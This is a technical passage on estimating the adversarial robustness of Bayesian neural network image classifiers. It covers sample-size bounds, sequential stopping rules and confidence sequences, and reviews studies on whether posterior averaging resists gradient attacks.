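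Multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues applied to the inputs of a fixed network, avoids the density ratio. They preferred it because importance sampling scales poorly with dimension. Applying it to weights would involve the same rounds of selecting and moving, but on drawn networks, each scored by its smallest lead in T. Scoring an input takes a single run of the network, but scoring a set of weights requires solving a verification problem. With 1,000 networks, ten moves each per round and a factor of ten gained per round, reaching p = 0.0001 takes about 31,000 scores, slightly more than the 29,956 checks of the zero-change rule. Splitting would save substantial work only for much smaller probabilities. At p = 10⁻⁸ it would take about 71,000 scores, against some 300 million checks. Its estimate would also lack a simple error bound, because the moved networks are correlated, and a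 verifier that runs out of time returns only a range for the score.

A literature search found no work that applies importance sampling or splitting to the weights of a Bayesian neural network to estimate p. The closest work may be *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), which estimates how often a trained agent fails from random starting conditions. It trains a predictor f of the failure probability, draws starting conditions as usual, accepts each with probability √f, and runs the experiment only on those accepted. For a Bayesian neural network, f could use the result of a quick attack to predict whether a drawn network changes its prediction. Drawing from q takes little compute, and only the accepted networks would need to be verified. The ratio q/g would be a constant divided by √f, so the number of weights would not enter it directly. The main risk is a network that changes its prediction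 even though its f is close to 0. The method would almost never check such a network, and if it did, that one network could dominate the estimate. Setting a minimum value for f would limit this risk and keep the weighted outcomes bounded, so Hoeffding's extension of the Okamoto bound would apply again.

The zero-change rule remains the practical choice for rare changes. When changes are not rare, fixing the number of draws in advance can also use more draws than necessary, because the number must be large enough for the hardest case. For the related task of finding the class with the highest averaged probability, *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* reports that adapting the number to each image took 48.6 draws on average, while a fixed number took 136 to reach the same agreement with a reference.

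The numbers below are for one test point and one input set. They assume that the networks are drawn independently and that every check is conclusive.

| Question | Method | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| What is p, within 0.075 (γ = 0.075)? | Okamoto | 292 |
| The same | Clopper–Pearson | 152 |
| What is p, within 0.01 (γ = 0.05)? | Okamoto | 18,445 |
| The same | Clopper–Pearson | at most 9,701 |
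| Is p below 0.01 (γ = 0.05)? | No changes seen | 299 |
| Is p below 0.0001 (γ = 0.05)? | No changes seen | 29,956 |
| Is p below 0.05 or above 0.15 (γ = 0.05)? | Sequential probability ratio test | about 55 on average if p = 0.05 |
| What is p, within 40% of its value, if p is near 0.001 (γ = 0.05)? | Clopper–Pearson | about 34,000 |

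## Stopping early without losing the guarantee

The fixed plan of 292 draws wastes verifier runs when the posterior's networks almost never change their prediction. If the networks are hard to verify and each takes 1,000 seconds, stopping after 94 draws instead of 292 saves about 55 hours for a single test point. Cardelli and colleagues therefore check after every network whether the results so far allow them to stop. The number of draws then depends on the results, so bounds that assume a fixed number of draws do not apply.

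### A bound that depends on p

The proportion of changes varies less from sample to sample when p is close to 0 or 1, which the Okamoto bound ignores. Pascal Massart published a sharper bound in 1990. For p up to 1/2 it is

P(|p̂ − p| > θ) ≤ 2 exp( −9nθ² / (2(3p + θ)(3(1 − p) − θ)) )

and for larger p one exchanges p and 1 − p. Setting the right-hand side equal to γ gives the number of draws:

n = (2 / (9θ²)) · ln(2/γ) · (3p + θ)(3(1 − p) − θ)

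With θ = γ = 0.075, the numbers are:

| p | Draws by Massart's bound |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 128 |
| 0.2 | 204 |
| 0.3 | 257 |
| 0.5 | 292 |

Jegourel and colleagues state the bound only for θ below both p and 1 − p, which excludes the first two rows. This matters because early stopping is most useful when p is small. The derivation shows what remains true there:

1. The proportion reaches p + θ or more with probability at most exp(−n·KL), where KL is the divergence between a coin with probability p + θ and one with probability p.
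2. This divergence equals θ²/2 times a weighted average of 1/(x(1 − x)) over all x between p and p + θ. The weight falls steadily from p to p + θ, so the average position of x is p + θ/3.
3. The function 1/(x(1 − x)) is convex, so its average is at least its value at p + θ/3. Inserting that value gives Massart's formula.

These steps only require p + θ to be below 1, so they cover overestimates even when p is smaller than θ. An underestimate by more than θ is impossible in that case, because the proportion would have to be negative. The bound therefore still holds when p is below θ, even without the factor 2.

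### Replacing p by the end of an interval

Nobody can use the formula directly, because it contains the unknown p. Jegourel and colleagues replace p with the least favourable value in a confidence interval computed from the same draws. Let I = [a, b] be an interval that misses p with probability at most α, where α is smaller than γ. Let x be the end of I nearer to 1/2, or 1/2 itself if I contains it. Their theorem is

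P(|p̂ − p| > θ) ≤ (Massart's bound with x in place of p) + P(I misses p)

The second term can be as large as α, so the first may be at most γ − α. Substituting x for p and γ − α for γ in the formula above gives the number of draws. For γ = 0.075 and α = 0.05, the logarithm rises from 3.28 to 4.38, so the method needs a third more draws than if p were known to equal x.

The gain can still be large for rare events. For the system that fails with a probability of about 0.0005, the sequential version took about 462,000 runs on average, compared with 184 million for the Okamoto bound.

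In *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking*, Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018) examined how to choose α. A small α leaves more of γ for Massart's bound but widens the interval. The best value depends on p, so it can't be known beforehand. For θ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the best α was between 0.0001 and 0.001 when p was 0.02, and between 0.01 and 0.015 when p was 0.25. They advise setting α closer to 0 than to γ. Cardelli and colleagues set α to two thirds of γ, well above what they advise.

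The 2017 and 2018 papers contain three errors that affect implementation. The 2017 theorem uses the interval endpoint farther from 1/2, which gives too few draws; the 2018 paper corrects this. The pseudocode in both papers doubles the number of draws, although the theorem does not require it. For p above 1/2, both papers print 3p + θ where the derivation gives 3p − θ. The last two errors only add unnecessary draws.

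### The algorithm step by step

Algorithm 1 of Cardelli and colleagues combines the two bounds. With θ = γ = 0.075 and α = 0.05, it runs as follows:

1. Compute the Okamoto number, 291.9, and round it up to get the first limit, n_max = 292. Set the number of draws n and the number of changes k to 0.
2. While n is below n_max, draw a set of weights from the posterior. For Problem 2, also draw the random reference class.
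3. Run the verifier on the resulting network. Add 1 to k if the prediction changes somewhere in T, and add 1 to n in either case.
4. Update the estimate p̂ = k/n.
5. Compute a 95% interval [a, b] for p from k and n.
6. Insert the end nearer to 1/2 into Massart's formula, with γ − α = 0.025, to get a required number n_M.
7. Set n_max to the smaller of n_M and 291.9, rounded up, and return to step 2.
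8. Once n has reached n_max, stop and report p̂.

Suppose no sampled network changes its prediction, and the interval is Clopper–Pearson. After 93 draws, the interval's upper end is 0.0389. Massart's formula then requires 93.2 draws, which rounds up to 94, so the run continues. After 94 draws, the upper end is 0.0385 and the formula requires 92.6 draws, which rounds up to 93, so the algorithm stops and reports 0. The upper end is below θ here, so the stated condition of Massart's bound doesn't hold, but the argument above covers this case.

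A single change delays the stop until draw 109. If about one network in twenty changes, the run takes roughly 165 draws. In general, the required number of draws is at most 171 when the upper end of the interval is 0.1 or less, and at most 181 when the lower end is 0.9 or more. These two limits would be equal without the misprinted sign, because counting changes is mathematically equivalent to counting constant networks. If between about 18% and 84% of the networks change, the interval never gets far enough from 1/2, and the run uses all 292 draws.

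The saving is smaller compared with the fixed Clopper–Pearson plan, which takes 152 draws for the same θ and γ. The algorithm stops within 152 draws only if about six or fewer of its draws show a change. It saves at most 58 draws, and for most values of p it needs more draws than the fixed plan.

### The gap in the proof

Jegourel and colleagues argue that their theorem applies to any pair of k and n, so it must apply to the pair at which the run stops. But the theorem relies on the coverage of a Clopper–Pearson interval, which holds separately for each n chosen beforehand, and the algorithm chooses n based on the results.

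Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. If an interval computed after 100 draws misses p in 5% of experiments, and another computed after 200 draws does too, the probability that at least one of them misses can exceed 5%. With unlimited draws, the fluctuations of the running proportion, measured in standard errors, have no upper limit, so the proportion eventually strays far enough for the interval to exclude the true value. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1 for the usual intervals and some values of p. They also found that most earlier work on estimating the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process had reused the same confidence level at every check, which invalidates its proofs. Their theorem does not show that Algorithm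 1 fails, because the theorem concerns unlimited draws and Algorithm 1 stops after at most 292.

Budde and colleagues examined a related rule, which recomputes an interval after every draw and stops once it is narrow enough. They conclude that this rule is generally unsound because the estimate and the width of the interval are correlated. An early run of constant networks both lowers the estimate and narrows the interval, so sampling can stop before later draws correct the estimate. For a target coverage of 90% and an error bound of 0.05, they calculated that the actual coverage fell below 90% for some values of p, even with Clopper–Pearson intervals. They accept a two-step version of the Massart method as sound, citing a later article by Jegourel, Sun and Dong. Neither conclusion establishes whether it is sound to apply Massart's bound after every draw.

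Simulations support the sequential Massart method. In 2017, Jegourel and colleagues ran it 200 times for each of seven values of p between 0.005 and 0.5, with γ = 0.05 and θ = 0.01 or 0.02. The estimate was off by more than θ in at most 2 of the 200 runs. With 2 failures in 200, the 97.5% upper limit on the failure probability is 3.6%, which is below the permitted 5%. The rule based on interval width failed in up to 16 of 200 runs. In 2018, Jegourel and colleagues tried other intervals inside the Massart method. With the Wald interval, 15 of 200 runs failed at p = 0.01. They recommend the Agresti–Coull interval as a compromise, but that interval's coverage is not guaranteed.

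The gap in the proof concerns runs that stop too soon. The running proportion, read backwards from later draws to earlier ones, is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value, so Massart's bound for m draws also limits the probability that the estimate is off by more than θ at m draws or at any later point. Runs that last at least as long as the true p requires are therefore safe, even though the results determine where they stop. A run stops too soon only if the interval misses p. The proof puts the probability of this at no more than α, but repeated checking can raise it above α. A smaller problem is that the limit of 292 is computed from all of γ, although the interval has already used α. A limit computed from γ − α would be 390.

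For the settings of Cardelli and colleagues, a direct calculation suggests that the gap is harmless. Before the limit of 292 draws, the algorithm can stop with a given number of changes at only one point: draw 94 for no changes, draw 109 for one, and about draw 175 for ten. The probability of a bad estimate is at most the sum of the binomial probabilities of the stopping points where k/n is more than 0.075 from p, plus the probability of a bad estimate at draw 292. This bound is about 0.002 for p = 0.15, 0.004 for p = 0.25 and 0.012 for p = 0.5, all far below the allowed 0.075. The published proof does not cover the algorithm, but no evidence shows that the algorithm fails. Other settings would need their own calculation.

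Jegourel and colleagues also tested a rule by Jianhua Chen that puts the running estimate, shifted slightly towards 1/2, into a similar formula. With θ = γ = 0.075, it would stop after 56 draws without a prediction change. Its coverage was good in all published tests, but Chen proved the error bound in only one direction.

### Two stages

The simplest valid replacement separates the draws that set the sample size from those that produce the estimate:

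1. Draw a first sample of fixed size and compute an interval for p that fails with probability at most α.
2. Choose the size of a second sample so that, for every p in the interval, its proportion is off by more than θ with probability at most γ − α.
3. Draw the second sample afresh, and report the proportion of changes in that sample alone.

Once the first sample is complete, the size of the second is fixed, and its draws are independent of the first. The estimate can be bad only if the interval does not contain p or the second sample happens to give an unusually large error, so the total failure probability is at most α + (γ − α) = γ.

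If none of the first 50 networks changes its prediction, the interval for p at α = 0.05 runs from 0 to 0.071. Massart's bound then requires 136 more draws, but 66 are enough when the binomial probabilities are computed exactly. The total is then 116 draws, fewer than the 152 needed with a fixed sample size. If about half of the first 50 networks change, however, the second sample needs up to 234 draws, for a total of up to 284. Two stages are therefore worth using only if one expects p to be near 0 or 1.

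### A few scheduled looks

Another valid plan uses all the draws but limits how often one may stop. One fixes the points at which to look and divides γ among them. The probability that any of the intervals misses p is then at most the sum of the shares, whatever rule decides when to stop. For θ = γ = 0.075, a possible plan is:

1. After 40 draws, compute a Clopper–Pearson interval with failure probability 0.0125. Stop if it is at most 0.15 wide.
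2. Otherwise continue to 100 draws and do the same, again with 0.0125.
3. Otherwise continue to 182 draws and use the remaining 0.05. The interval is then narrow enough for any number of changes.

The midpoint of the final interval is within 0.075 of p with probability at least 92.5%. The run stops at the first look if no network has changed its prediction, and at the second if at most eight have. Allowing early stopping raises the maximum number of draws from 152 to 182. The shares may be unequal, but one must fix them and the schedule before seeing any results.

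If the schedule has no end, the shares must have a finite sum. Look i can receive 6γ/(π²i²), since these shares add up to γ. Kueffner and colleagues show that if the share shrinks by a constant factor from one look to the next and the looks are evenly spaced, the guaranteed width of the intervals never shrinks to 0. This happens because the required confidence rises as fast as the number of draws. They recommend slowly falling shares and increasingly sparse looks.

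Jesse Frey proposed an exact method that allows checking the interval after every draw. It calculates a stricter confidence level in advance, so that stopping once the interval is narrow enough still gives the intended coverage overall. Budde and colleagues call the method sound but report that the calculation becomes very hard for sample sizes between 100 and 1,000. Jegourel and colleagues could not complete the calculation for error bounds below 0.1.

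### Confidence sequences and betting

A confidence sequence provides an interval after every draw, and all of the intervals contain p at once with the stated probability:

P( p lies in C_n for every n ) ≥ 1 − γ

An ordinary confidence interval has its stated probability of containing the true value at each sample size n taken separately. If the intervals for all n instead contain the true value simultaneously with that probability, the guarantee holds under any stopping rule, including stopping because the money has run out. One can also stop, look at the result and decide to continue. Because the guarantee covers all the intervals at once, one can keep the highest lower end and the lowest upper end seen so far.

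One way to build such a sequence is to bet against each candidate value q for the change probability. The version of Kueffner and colleagues for yes-or-no outcomes works like this:

1. Start with a capital of 1 for each q.
2. Before each draw, predict the probability u of a change from the earlier results only. A simple prediction is u = (changes so far + 1) / (draws so far + 2).
3. If the network changes its prediction, multiply the capital by u/q. If it does not, multiply it by (1 − u)/(1 − q).
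4. Reject q for good once its capital reaches 1/γ. The values not yet rejected form the interval.

If q equals the true p, the average multiplier is p · u/p + (1 − p) · (1 − u)/(1 − p) = 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, capital that starts at 1 and never goes negative in a fair game has probability at most γ of ever reaching 1/γ. The procedure therefore rejects the true p with probability at most γ, however long it runs. The capital resembles the ratio L in Wald's sequential test, except that a running prediction replaces the fixed alternative p₁.

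With the prediction in step 2, the capital after k changes in n draws is at least 1/γ if the probability of exactly k changes under q is at most γ/(n + 1). Suppose γ = 0.075, so that the capital has to reach 13.3, and no sampled network changes its prediction. For q = 0.15, the capital is 12.3 after 38 draws and 14.1 after 39. The interval is then at most 0.15 wide, so its midpoint is within 0.075 of p. Reporting an estimate of 0 with the same error bound requires rejecting every q above 0.075, which takes 92 draws. Algorithm 1 needs two more draws for the same statement, and its proof is incomplete, whereas the proof here is complete.

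The table compares the methods for θ = γ = 0.075. The Okamoto and sequential Massart rows give the raw proportion, and the other rows give the midpoint of the interval.

| Method | No network changes | 5% change | Half change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okamoto, fixed number | 292 | 292 | 292 |
| Clopper–Pearson, fixed number | 152 | 152 | 152 |
| Sequential Massart (proof incomplete) | 94 | about 165 | 292 |
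| Three scheduled looks | 40 | 100 | 182 |
| Betting sequence | 39 | about 100 | about 480 |

The betting sequence needs many draws when p is near 1/2, because its guarantee covers an unlimited number of draws. To limit the number of draws, one can give 0.025 of γ to a betting sequence and keep 0.05 for a single Clopper–Pearson interval after 182 draws. A run that finds no prediction changes then stops after 47 draws, and no run takes more than 182.

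### Parallel checks and undecided networks

Running the checks in parallel can introduce a bias. An attack may find a changed prediction within seconds, while a proof that the prediction is constant takes minutes. If 50 machines run at once, the first results are therefore mostly changes, and a rule that counts results as they arrive may stop because of this excess. To avoid the bias, one has to count the networks in the order they were drawn and wait for any checks that are still running. The parallel version of the Massart method by Jegourel and colleagues likewise waits until every machine has returned a result before it updates the common total.

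Scheduled looks and confidence sequences remain valid when some networks are undecided. As with a fixed number of draws, undecided networks count as constant for the lower end of the interval and as changed for the upper end, which makes the interval wider. If more than 15% of the networks remain undecided, the interval cannot become narrow enough for θ = 0.075, and the run needs a maximum number of draws or a better verifier.

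All these methods also assume independent draws. An HMC chain stuck in a robust region produces a long series of constant networks, the pattern that makes every early-stopping rule stop soonest.

### Adaptive sampling for the averaged prediction

*When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* uses confidence sequences for a related task. It applies them to the class probabilities that a Bayesian network averages over its draws, which gives each class a lower and an upper limit on its average probability. Sampling stops once the leading class's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the others. For each input, the returned class has the highest posterior average with probability at least 95%.

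The experiment tested 1,000 images on a CIFAR-100 classifier with a Laplace approximation over all its weights. It allowed up to 200 draws per image and checked the rule at eight scheduled points, the first after 16 draws. The adaptive method agreed with a reference average of 1,000 separate draws on 99.8% of the images. It used 48.6 draws per image on average, while using a fixed number of draws required 136 for the same agreement. Half of the images needed at most 24 draws.

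About 10% of the images reached the limit of 200 draws without a decision, so their predicted classes carry no guarantee. For every image on which the rule stopped, the result agreed with the reference.

Stopping early took 0.253 seconds per image, including 0.055 seconds to compute the intervals, compared with 0.566 seconds for the fixed plan of 136 draws. The time spent on intervals is noticeable because each draw requires only a single run of the network. When each draw requires a verifier, computing an interval takes negligible time by comparison, and one can check the interval after every draw.

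The guarantee establishes which class the full posterior average predicts at one input. It does not establish whether that class stays the same throughout T, which would require bounds that hold for every input in T at once.

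## Comparing radii, test points and inference methods

A count over 292 networks estimates p for one test point and one input set. Studies usually report many estimates, for several radii, dozens of images and more than one inference method. If each estimate's error has a probability of up to 0.075 of exceeding its bound, the probability that at least one error exceeds its bound can be much higher. A guarantee that covers all the estimates at once requires more draws when there are many test points, but covering a range of radii requires no extra draws.

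### One guarantee for every radius

Consider balls or boxes of increasing radius ε around x*. An input that changes a network's prediction and lies in one ball also lies in every larger one. Each drawn network w therefore has a critical radius R(w) at which its prediction first changes, and

p(ε) = P( R(w) ≤ ε )

As a function of ε, p is the cumulative distribution function of R. The proportion of drawn networks that have changed by radius ε, written p̂(ε), is the empirical version of that function. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between the two:

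P( |p̂(ε) − p(ε)| > θ for at least one ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nθ²)

The right-hand side is the same as in the Okamoto bound for a single radius, so with θ = γ = 0.075 the same 292 draws are enough for the whole curve. The bound is loose for one radius but nearly exact for the curve. With 292 draws, the estimate of a smooth curve is off by more than 0.075 somewhere in about 7% of experiments, compared with about 1.2% at a single radius where p = 0.5.

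Because the guarantee holds at every radius, one may choose the radius after seeing the results. To keep p at or below 0.1, one can take the largest radius at which no more than 7 of the 292 networks have changed their predictions, since 7/292 + 0.075 is just below 0.1. The radius by which half of all networks have changed their predictions lies between the radii at which p̂ reaches 0.425 and 0.575. Budde and colleagues recommend the inequality for estimating average rewards in model checking and also point out that it bounds the probabilities for all thresholds at once.

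Bisection reduces the number of checks needed to find a network's critical radius. For the eight radii from 1/255 to 8/255, the search starts in the middle and moves to a larger radius after a proof that the prediction does not change, or to a smaller one after finding an input that changes it. This takes at most four checks per network instead of eight. If a check is undecided, the critical radius is known only to lie between l, the largest radius with a proof, and u, the distance from x* to the nearest changing input found. Using u for every network gives a curve that is never too high, and using l gives one that is never too low. Subtracting θ from the lower curve and adding θ to the upper one gives a valid band.

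The band has the same width everywhere, so, like the Okamoto bound, it is uninformative where p is small. A user who cares about five particular radii can choose them beforehand, give each a failure probability of 0.015, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval at each. With no changes in 292 draws, the upper limit is about 0.017, compared with 0.075 for the band.

The same approach works for the threshold δ in Problem 1. For a fixed T, each network has a largest shift of its softmax output, and p₁ is the probability that this shift exceeds δ. If the verifier returns the largest shift, one run per network is enough for every δ. A grid over both ε and δ needs more draws, because the inequality covers all values of only one of the two parameters at once. With ten radii and any number of thresholds, dividing γ by ten raises the number of draws from 292 to 497.

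In all these cases, the number of draws must be fixed beforehand. Stopping early at one radius because its estimate looks precise enough voids the guarantee for the curve.

### Many test points

Different test points have no natural order, so there is no single curve to bound. The usual tool is the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. For m test points, each gets γ/m, and the Okamoto bound becomes

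n = ln(2m/γ) / (2θ²)

For 50 test points with θ = γ = 0.075, this gives 640 draws instead of 292. The number of draws grows slowly with the number of test points, and 10,000 points require only 1,111. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, about 456 draws are enough for 50 points. The 640 draws from the Okamoto bound, though, also cover every radius at all 50 points, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality requires the same number.

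The same networks can be used at every test point, because the union bound holds even when the estimates are dependent. The draws behind each estimate must still be independent. Reuse saves a lot of time with HMC, where drawing a network is slow, but each network must still be checked at every point. Checking 640 networks at 50 points takes 32,000 verifier runs, compared with 14,600 for 292 networks.

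If only the average of p over the 50 points is needed, 292 networks are enough. Each network changes its prediction at some share of the points, and this share is between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's extension of the Okamoto bound applies. The average describes only those 50 images. If they are a random sample from a larger collection, the choice of images adds its own error. Even if p were known exactly for each of the 50, the same inequality would put the collection's average only within 0.18 of theirs.

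### Comparing requirements and posteriors

Two requirements on the output are best compared on the same draws. Suppose the first requirement is that a network keeps its class throughout T, and the second is that no class probability changes by more than 0.2. Of 300 sampled networks, 30 violate the first, 45 violate the second, and 27 violate both. The separate 95% intervals for the violation probabilities are roughly 0.07 to 0.14 and 0.11 to 0.20. Because these intervals overlap, they do not show which requirement is harder to meet.

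In the paired comparison, the difference depends only on the networks that violate exactly one of the two requirements. Of the 300 networks, 27 violate both and 252 violate neither, while 18 violate only the limit on probabilities and 3 violate only the requirement on the class. If the two probabilities were equal, each of these last 21 networks would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would occur with probability 0.0015. This is strong evidence that the probabilities differ. The estimated difference is 15/300, or 0.05.

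When one requirement implies the other, as with δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the difference between their probabilities is the probability that the largest shift lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Since this event has a yes-or-no outcome, an ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval applies.

Two inference methods give different networks, which cannot be paired in this way. Hoeffding's inequality can still bound the error in the difference between two independent estimates. With 292 draws from each posterior and γ = 0.075, the estimated difference is within 0.106 of the true one. Two posteriors with estimates of 0.20 and 0.28 at the same image may therefore have the same p.

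### The experiments of 2019

Cardelli and colleagues compared HMC, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout in three experiments, all using ReLU networks. The digits are small grey images from MNIST, a standard dataset.

| | Ones and sevens | All ten digits | Two kinds of traffic sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Fully connected, 512 hidden units | Fully connected | Convolutional, about 4.3 million weights |
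| Quantity | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 2 |
| Input set | Box over a few image features | Reached by the attack, strength ε | Reached by the attack, strength ε |
| Check | Reachability method of Ruan and colleagues | Gradient attacks | Gradient attacks |

Only the experiment on ones and sevens used verification. It covered two randomly chosen images and a grid of values for the box size ε and the threshold δ. With HMC and variational inference, the estimated robustness fell smoothly as the box grew or the threshold shrank. With dropout, it fell almost directly from 1 to 0, so nearly all the sampled networks responded the same way. The three methods had similar accuracy. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates uncertainty about the weights.

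For all ten digits, they attacked networks at 50 random test images. The estimates for dropout, and to a lesser degree for variational inference, clustered near 0 and 1, while those for HMC clustered around their mean. Weak attacks consistently failed against the dropout networks, and strong attacks succeeded less often against the HMC networks than against the others. Dropout gave the best ordinary accuracy, so they describe the choice between methods as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The estimate for one image took 120 seconds on average and used at most 292 networks, or at least 0.4 seconds per network. That is plausible for an attack, but it doesn't indicate how long proofs would take for networks of this size.

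The traffic-sign results show how much the definition matters. An early version of the paper said that the HMC network kept some robustness under strong attacks. The published version instead attributes the HMC and dropout estimates that stay above zero at large ε to the random class in Problem 2. A network whose predictions are uncertain under attack may still produce the original class by chance. The variational networks were overconfident on the attacked images, and their estimated robustness dropped to zero. A comparison based on p would remove this effect.

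The random class may also explain part of the result for digits. The HMC network classified only about 87% of the MNIST test images correctly, and images the network is uncertain about have intermediate values of p₂ even without an attack. Feng and colleagues later reached 99.3% on MNIST with a small convolutional network sampled by HMC, so the 2019 run may have been too short or badly tuned.

Some estimates may also fall outside their error bounds. With 50 images and γ = 0.075 for each, the guarantee allows an average of up to 3.75 such misses for each combination of method and attack strength. The real number is probably smaller, because the calculation for these settings put the failure probability at no more than about 0.012 when p is 0.5, or at most about 0.6 misses in 50. Both figures assume independent draws, which HMC does not provide.

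None of this affects the large contrast between dropout and the other two methods on the two verified images, though that is a small sample. The ranking based on attacks is weaker evidence, because attacks overstate robustness by an amount that can differ between inference methods. A method can look robust because its networks' gradients are hard for an attack to follow.

### An argument that averaging protects

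The apparent advantage of HMC fits a theory published soon after. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that averaging over the posterior cancels the gradients that attacks need. Their argument starts from the data manifold, the thin surface within the space of all possible images on which realistic images lie.

1. With unlimited data and an extremely wide network, training reaches zero loss everywhere on the manifold. The loss cannot change along the surface, so any remaining gradient is perpendicular to it.
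2. For each such network there is another set of weights with the same outputs on the manifold and exactly the opposite perpendicular gradient.
3. Both fit the data equally well. Under a flat prior they have the same posterior density, and their gradients cancel in the average.

The averaged loss then has a gradient of zero at every point of the manifold, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The theorem assumes unlimited data and width, a fully trained network, a smooth manifold and the exact posterior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that no real network reaches this limit and that no rigorous diagnostic shows how close a given network is to it.

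The third step also had a gap. It requires the whole set of weights with a given gradient to be as probable as the set with the opposite gradient, and finding two weight vectors with equal density does not show this. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, call the earlier cancellation a conjecture and prove it under different assumptions. Their proof relies on an infinitely wide network with independent Gaussian priors behaving like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The posterior mean at x is then a weighted sum of terms K(x, x_i), one for each training input x_i. For fully connected networks, K depends only on the dot products of x with x_i, x with itself, and x_i with itself. If all the data lie in a flat subspace and x moves perpendicular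 to it, the dot product of x with every x_i stays the same, and the dot product of x with itself changes only to second order. The slope of the posterior mean in that direction is therefore zero.

This proof holds for any number of training examples, but it assumes the data lie in a flat subspace, which images do not. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved manifolds, because distant training points usually have little influence. In a toy problem with data on a line in the plane, the average gradient perpendicular to the line was 0.056 for an HMC posterior and 0.43 for ordinary training with 16 hidden units, and 0.013 and 0.12 with 512.

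The theorem concerns the averaged prediction and gives no bound on p. Suppose two networks are equally likely, and let t be the signed distance moved perpendicular to the data. Class A leads class B by 1 + 5t in the first network and by 1 − 5t in the second. The slopes cancel, so the average lead is 1 for every t. But if T contains all t from −0.3 to 0.3, each network changes its prediction inside T, the first below −0.2 and the second above 0.2, so p = 1. The averaged softmax probability of A falls only from 0.73 at t = 0 to 0.65 at the ends of T, so the averaged prediction stays at A. Bortolussi and colleagues state that their protection holds even when every drawn network is vulnerable.

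A zero gradient at x* also does not prove that the prediction stays the same across the rest of T. The average gradient may be nonzero off the manifold, where a PGD search from a random starting point begins. The one-step attack is another exception in practice, as Carbone and colleagues note, because it uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a tiny gradient with the right signs works as well as a large one.

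Their experiments seemed to confirm the theory. They attacked the averaged prediction on 500 images with a maximum-norm radius of 0.1, averaging each gradient over 250 draws. Under PGD, the HMC network still gave the correct digit for 97.0% of the images, and the variational network for 93.8%. Randomly moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 lowered the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%. They concluded that the gradients carried no useful information. But when an attack lowers accuracy less than random noise does, the attack may also not be working properly.

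Bortolussi and colleagues got lower figures in a second set of experiments, which used networks with 512 hidden units and again a radius of 0.1 on MNIST. PGD attacks failed 33.4% of the time against an ordinarily trained network, 50.8% against a variational one and 86.4% against an HMC one. Accuracy on unaltered images fell in the same order, from 98.4% to 97.4% to 91.4%. They also tried an attack that only queries the network's outputs, and it too was least successful against HMC. However, it estimates the gradient from small differences in those outputs, so it is not a fully independent test.

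### Attacks on the averaged prediction

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind these results and found three problems, all of which weaken the attack.

The code applied softmax twice. Standard attack software takes raw scores and applies softmax itself, but a Bayesian neural network outputs averaged probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into e/(e + 9), or about 0.23, so the attack uses a nearly flat output.

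The code also averaged the gradients of the networks' losses, when it should have used the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Because the loss has no upper limit, an attack can raise the average loss greatly by making one network in a hundred extremely wrong, but this lowers the averaged probability of the correct class by at most 0.01.

Finally, the networks produced very large scores. If one score exceeds the others by 20, its softmax value rounds to exactly 1 in single precision, and the computed gradient can be exactly 0. This rounding left the attack without a usable gradient for many images, a problem unrelated to gradients cancelling across the posterior.

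After correcting the code and rescaling the scores, Feng and colleagues ran a 40-step PGD attack. The HMC network's accuracy under attack was 2.19%, compared with the 97.0% reported in 2020, and the variational network's was 0.07%, compared with 93.8%. Comparing these figures overstates the effect of the coding errors, because the new attack used a radius of 0.3 and the original used 0.1. A change of 0.3 in every pixel is large for a grey image, although 0.3 is the usual test radius for MNIST.

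Their own experiments give a fairer comparison because Bayesian and ordinary networks of the same design were attacked in the same way. Each attack step used 10 draws from the posterior, and each prediction was averaged over 100 draws. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
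| MNIST, 0.3 | HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| | Ordinary | 99.3% | 1.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | HMC | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| | Ordinary | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Dropout | 94.1% | 4.2% |
| | Variational inference | 94.8% | 5.3% |
| | Ordinary | 93.5% | 4.7% |

The row for HMC on Fashion-MNIST is the most informative because Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% under PGD with the same data and radius. The networks differed, so the coding errors may not account for the whole gap. But the table shows no evidence that a Bayesian network resists attack better than an ordinary one, and Feng and colleagues found no significant difference at smaller radii either.

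They dispute the theorem's relevance to the networks people train, not the theorem itself. Their HMC results cover only a network with about 100,000 weights, and they leave open how larger networks would behave. There is currently little evidence that ordinary Bayesian inference makes the averaged prediction resistant.

They also tested Cardelli and colleagues' suggestion that the uncertainty of an HMC posterior might help to flag adversarial inputs. They mixed equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones, and averaged the accuracy on the remainder over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5% and a random one 50%. Against an attack that first changes the prediction and then lowers the uncertainty, HMC did better than the approximate inference methods, but not well enough to be a useful detector. It scored 60.2% on MNIST and 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST.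 The approximate methods scored between 17.5% and 28.9%, which means that they mostly rejected the unaltered images.

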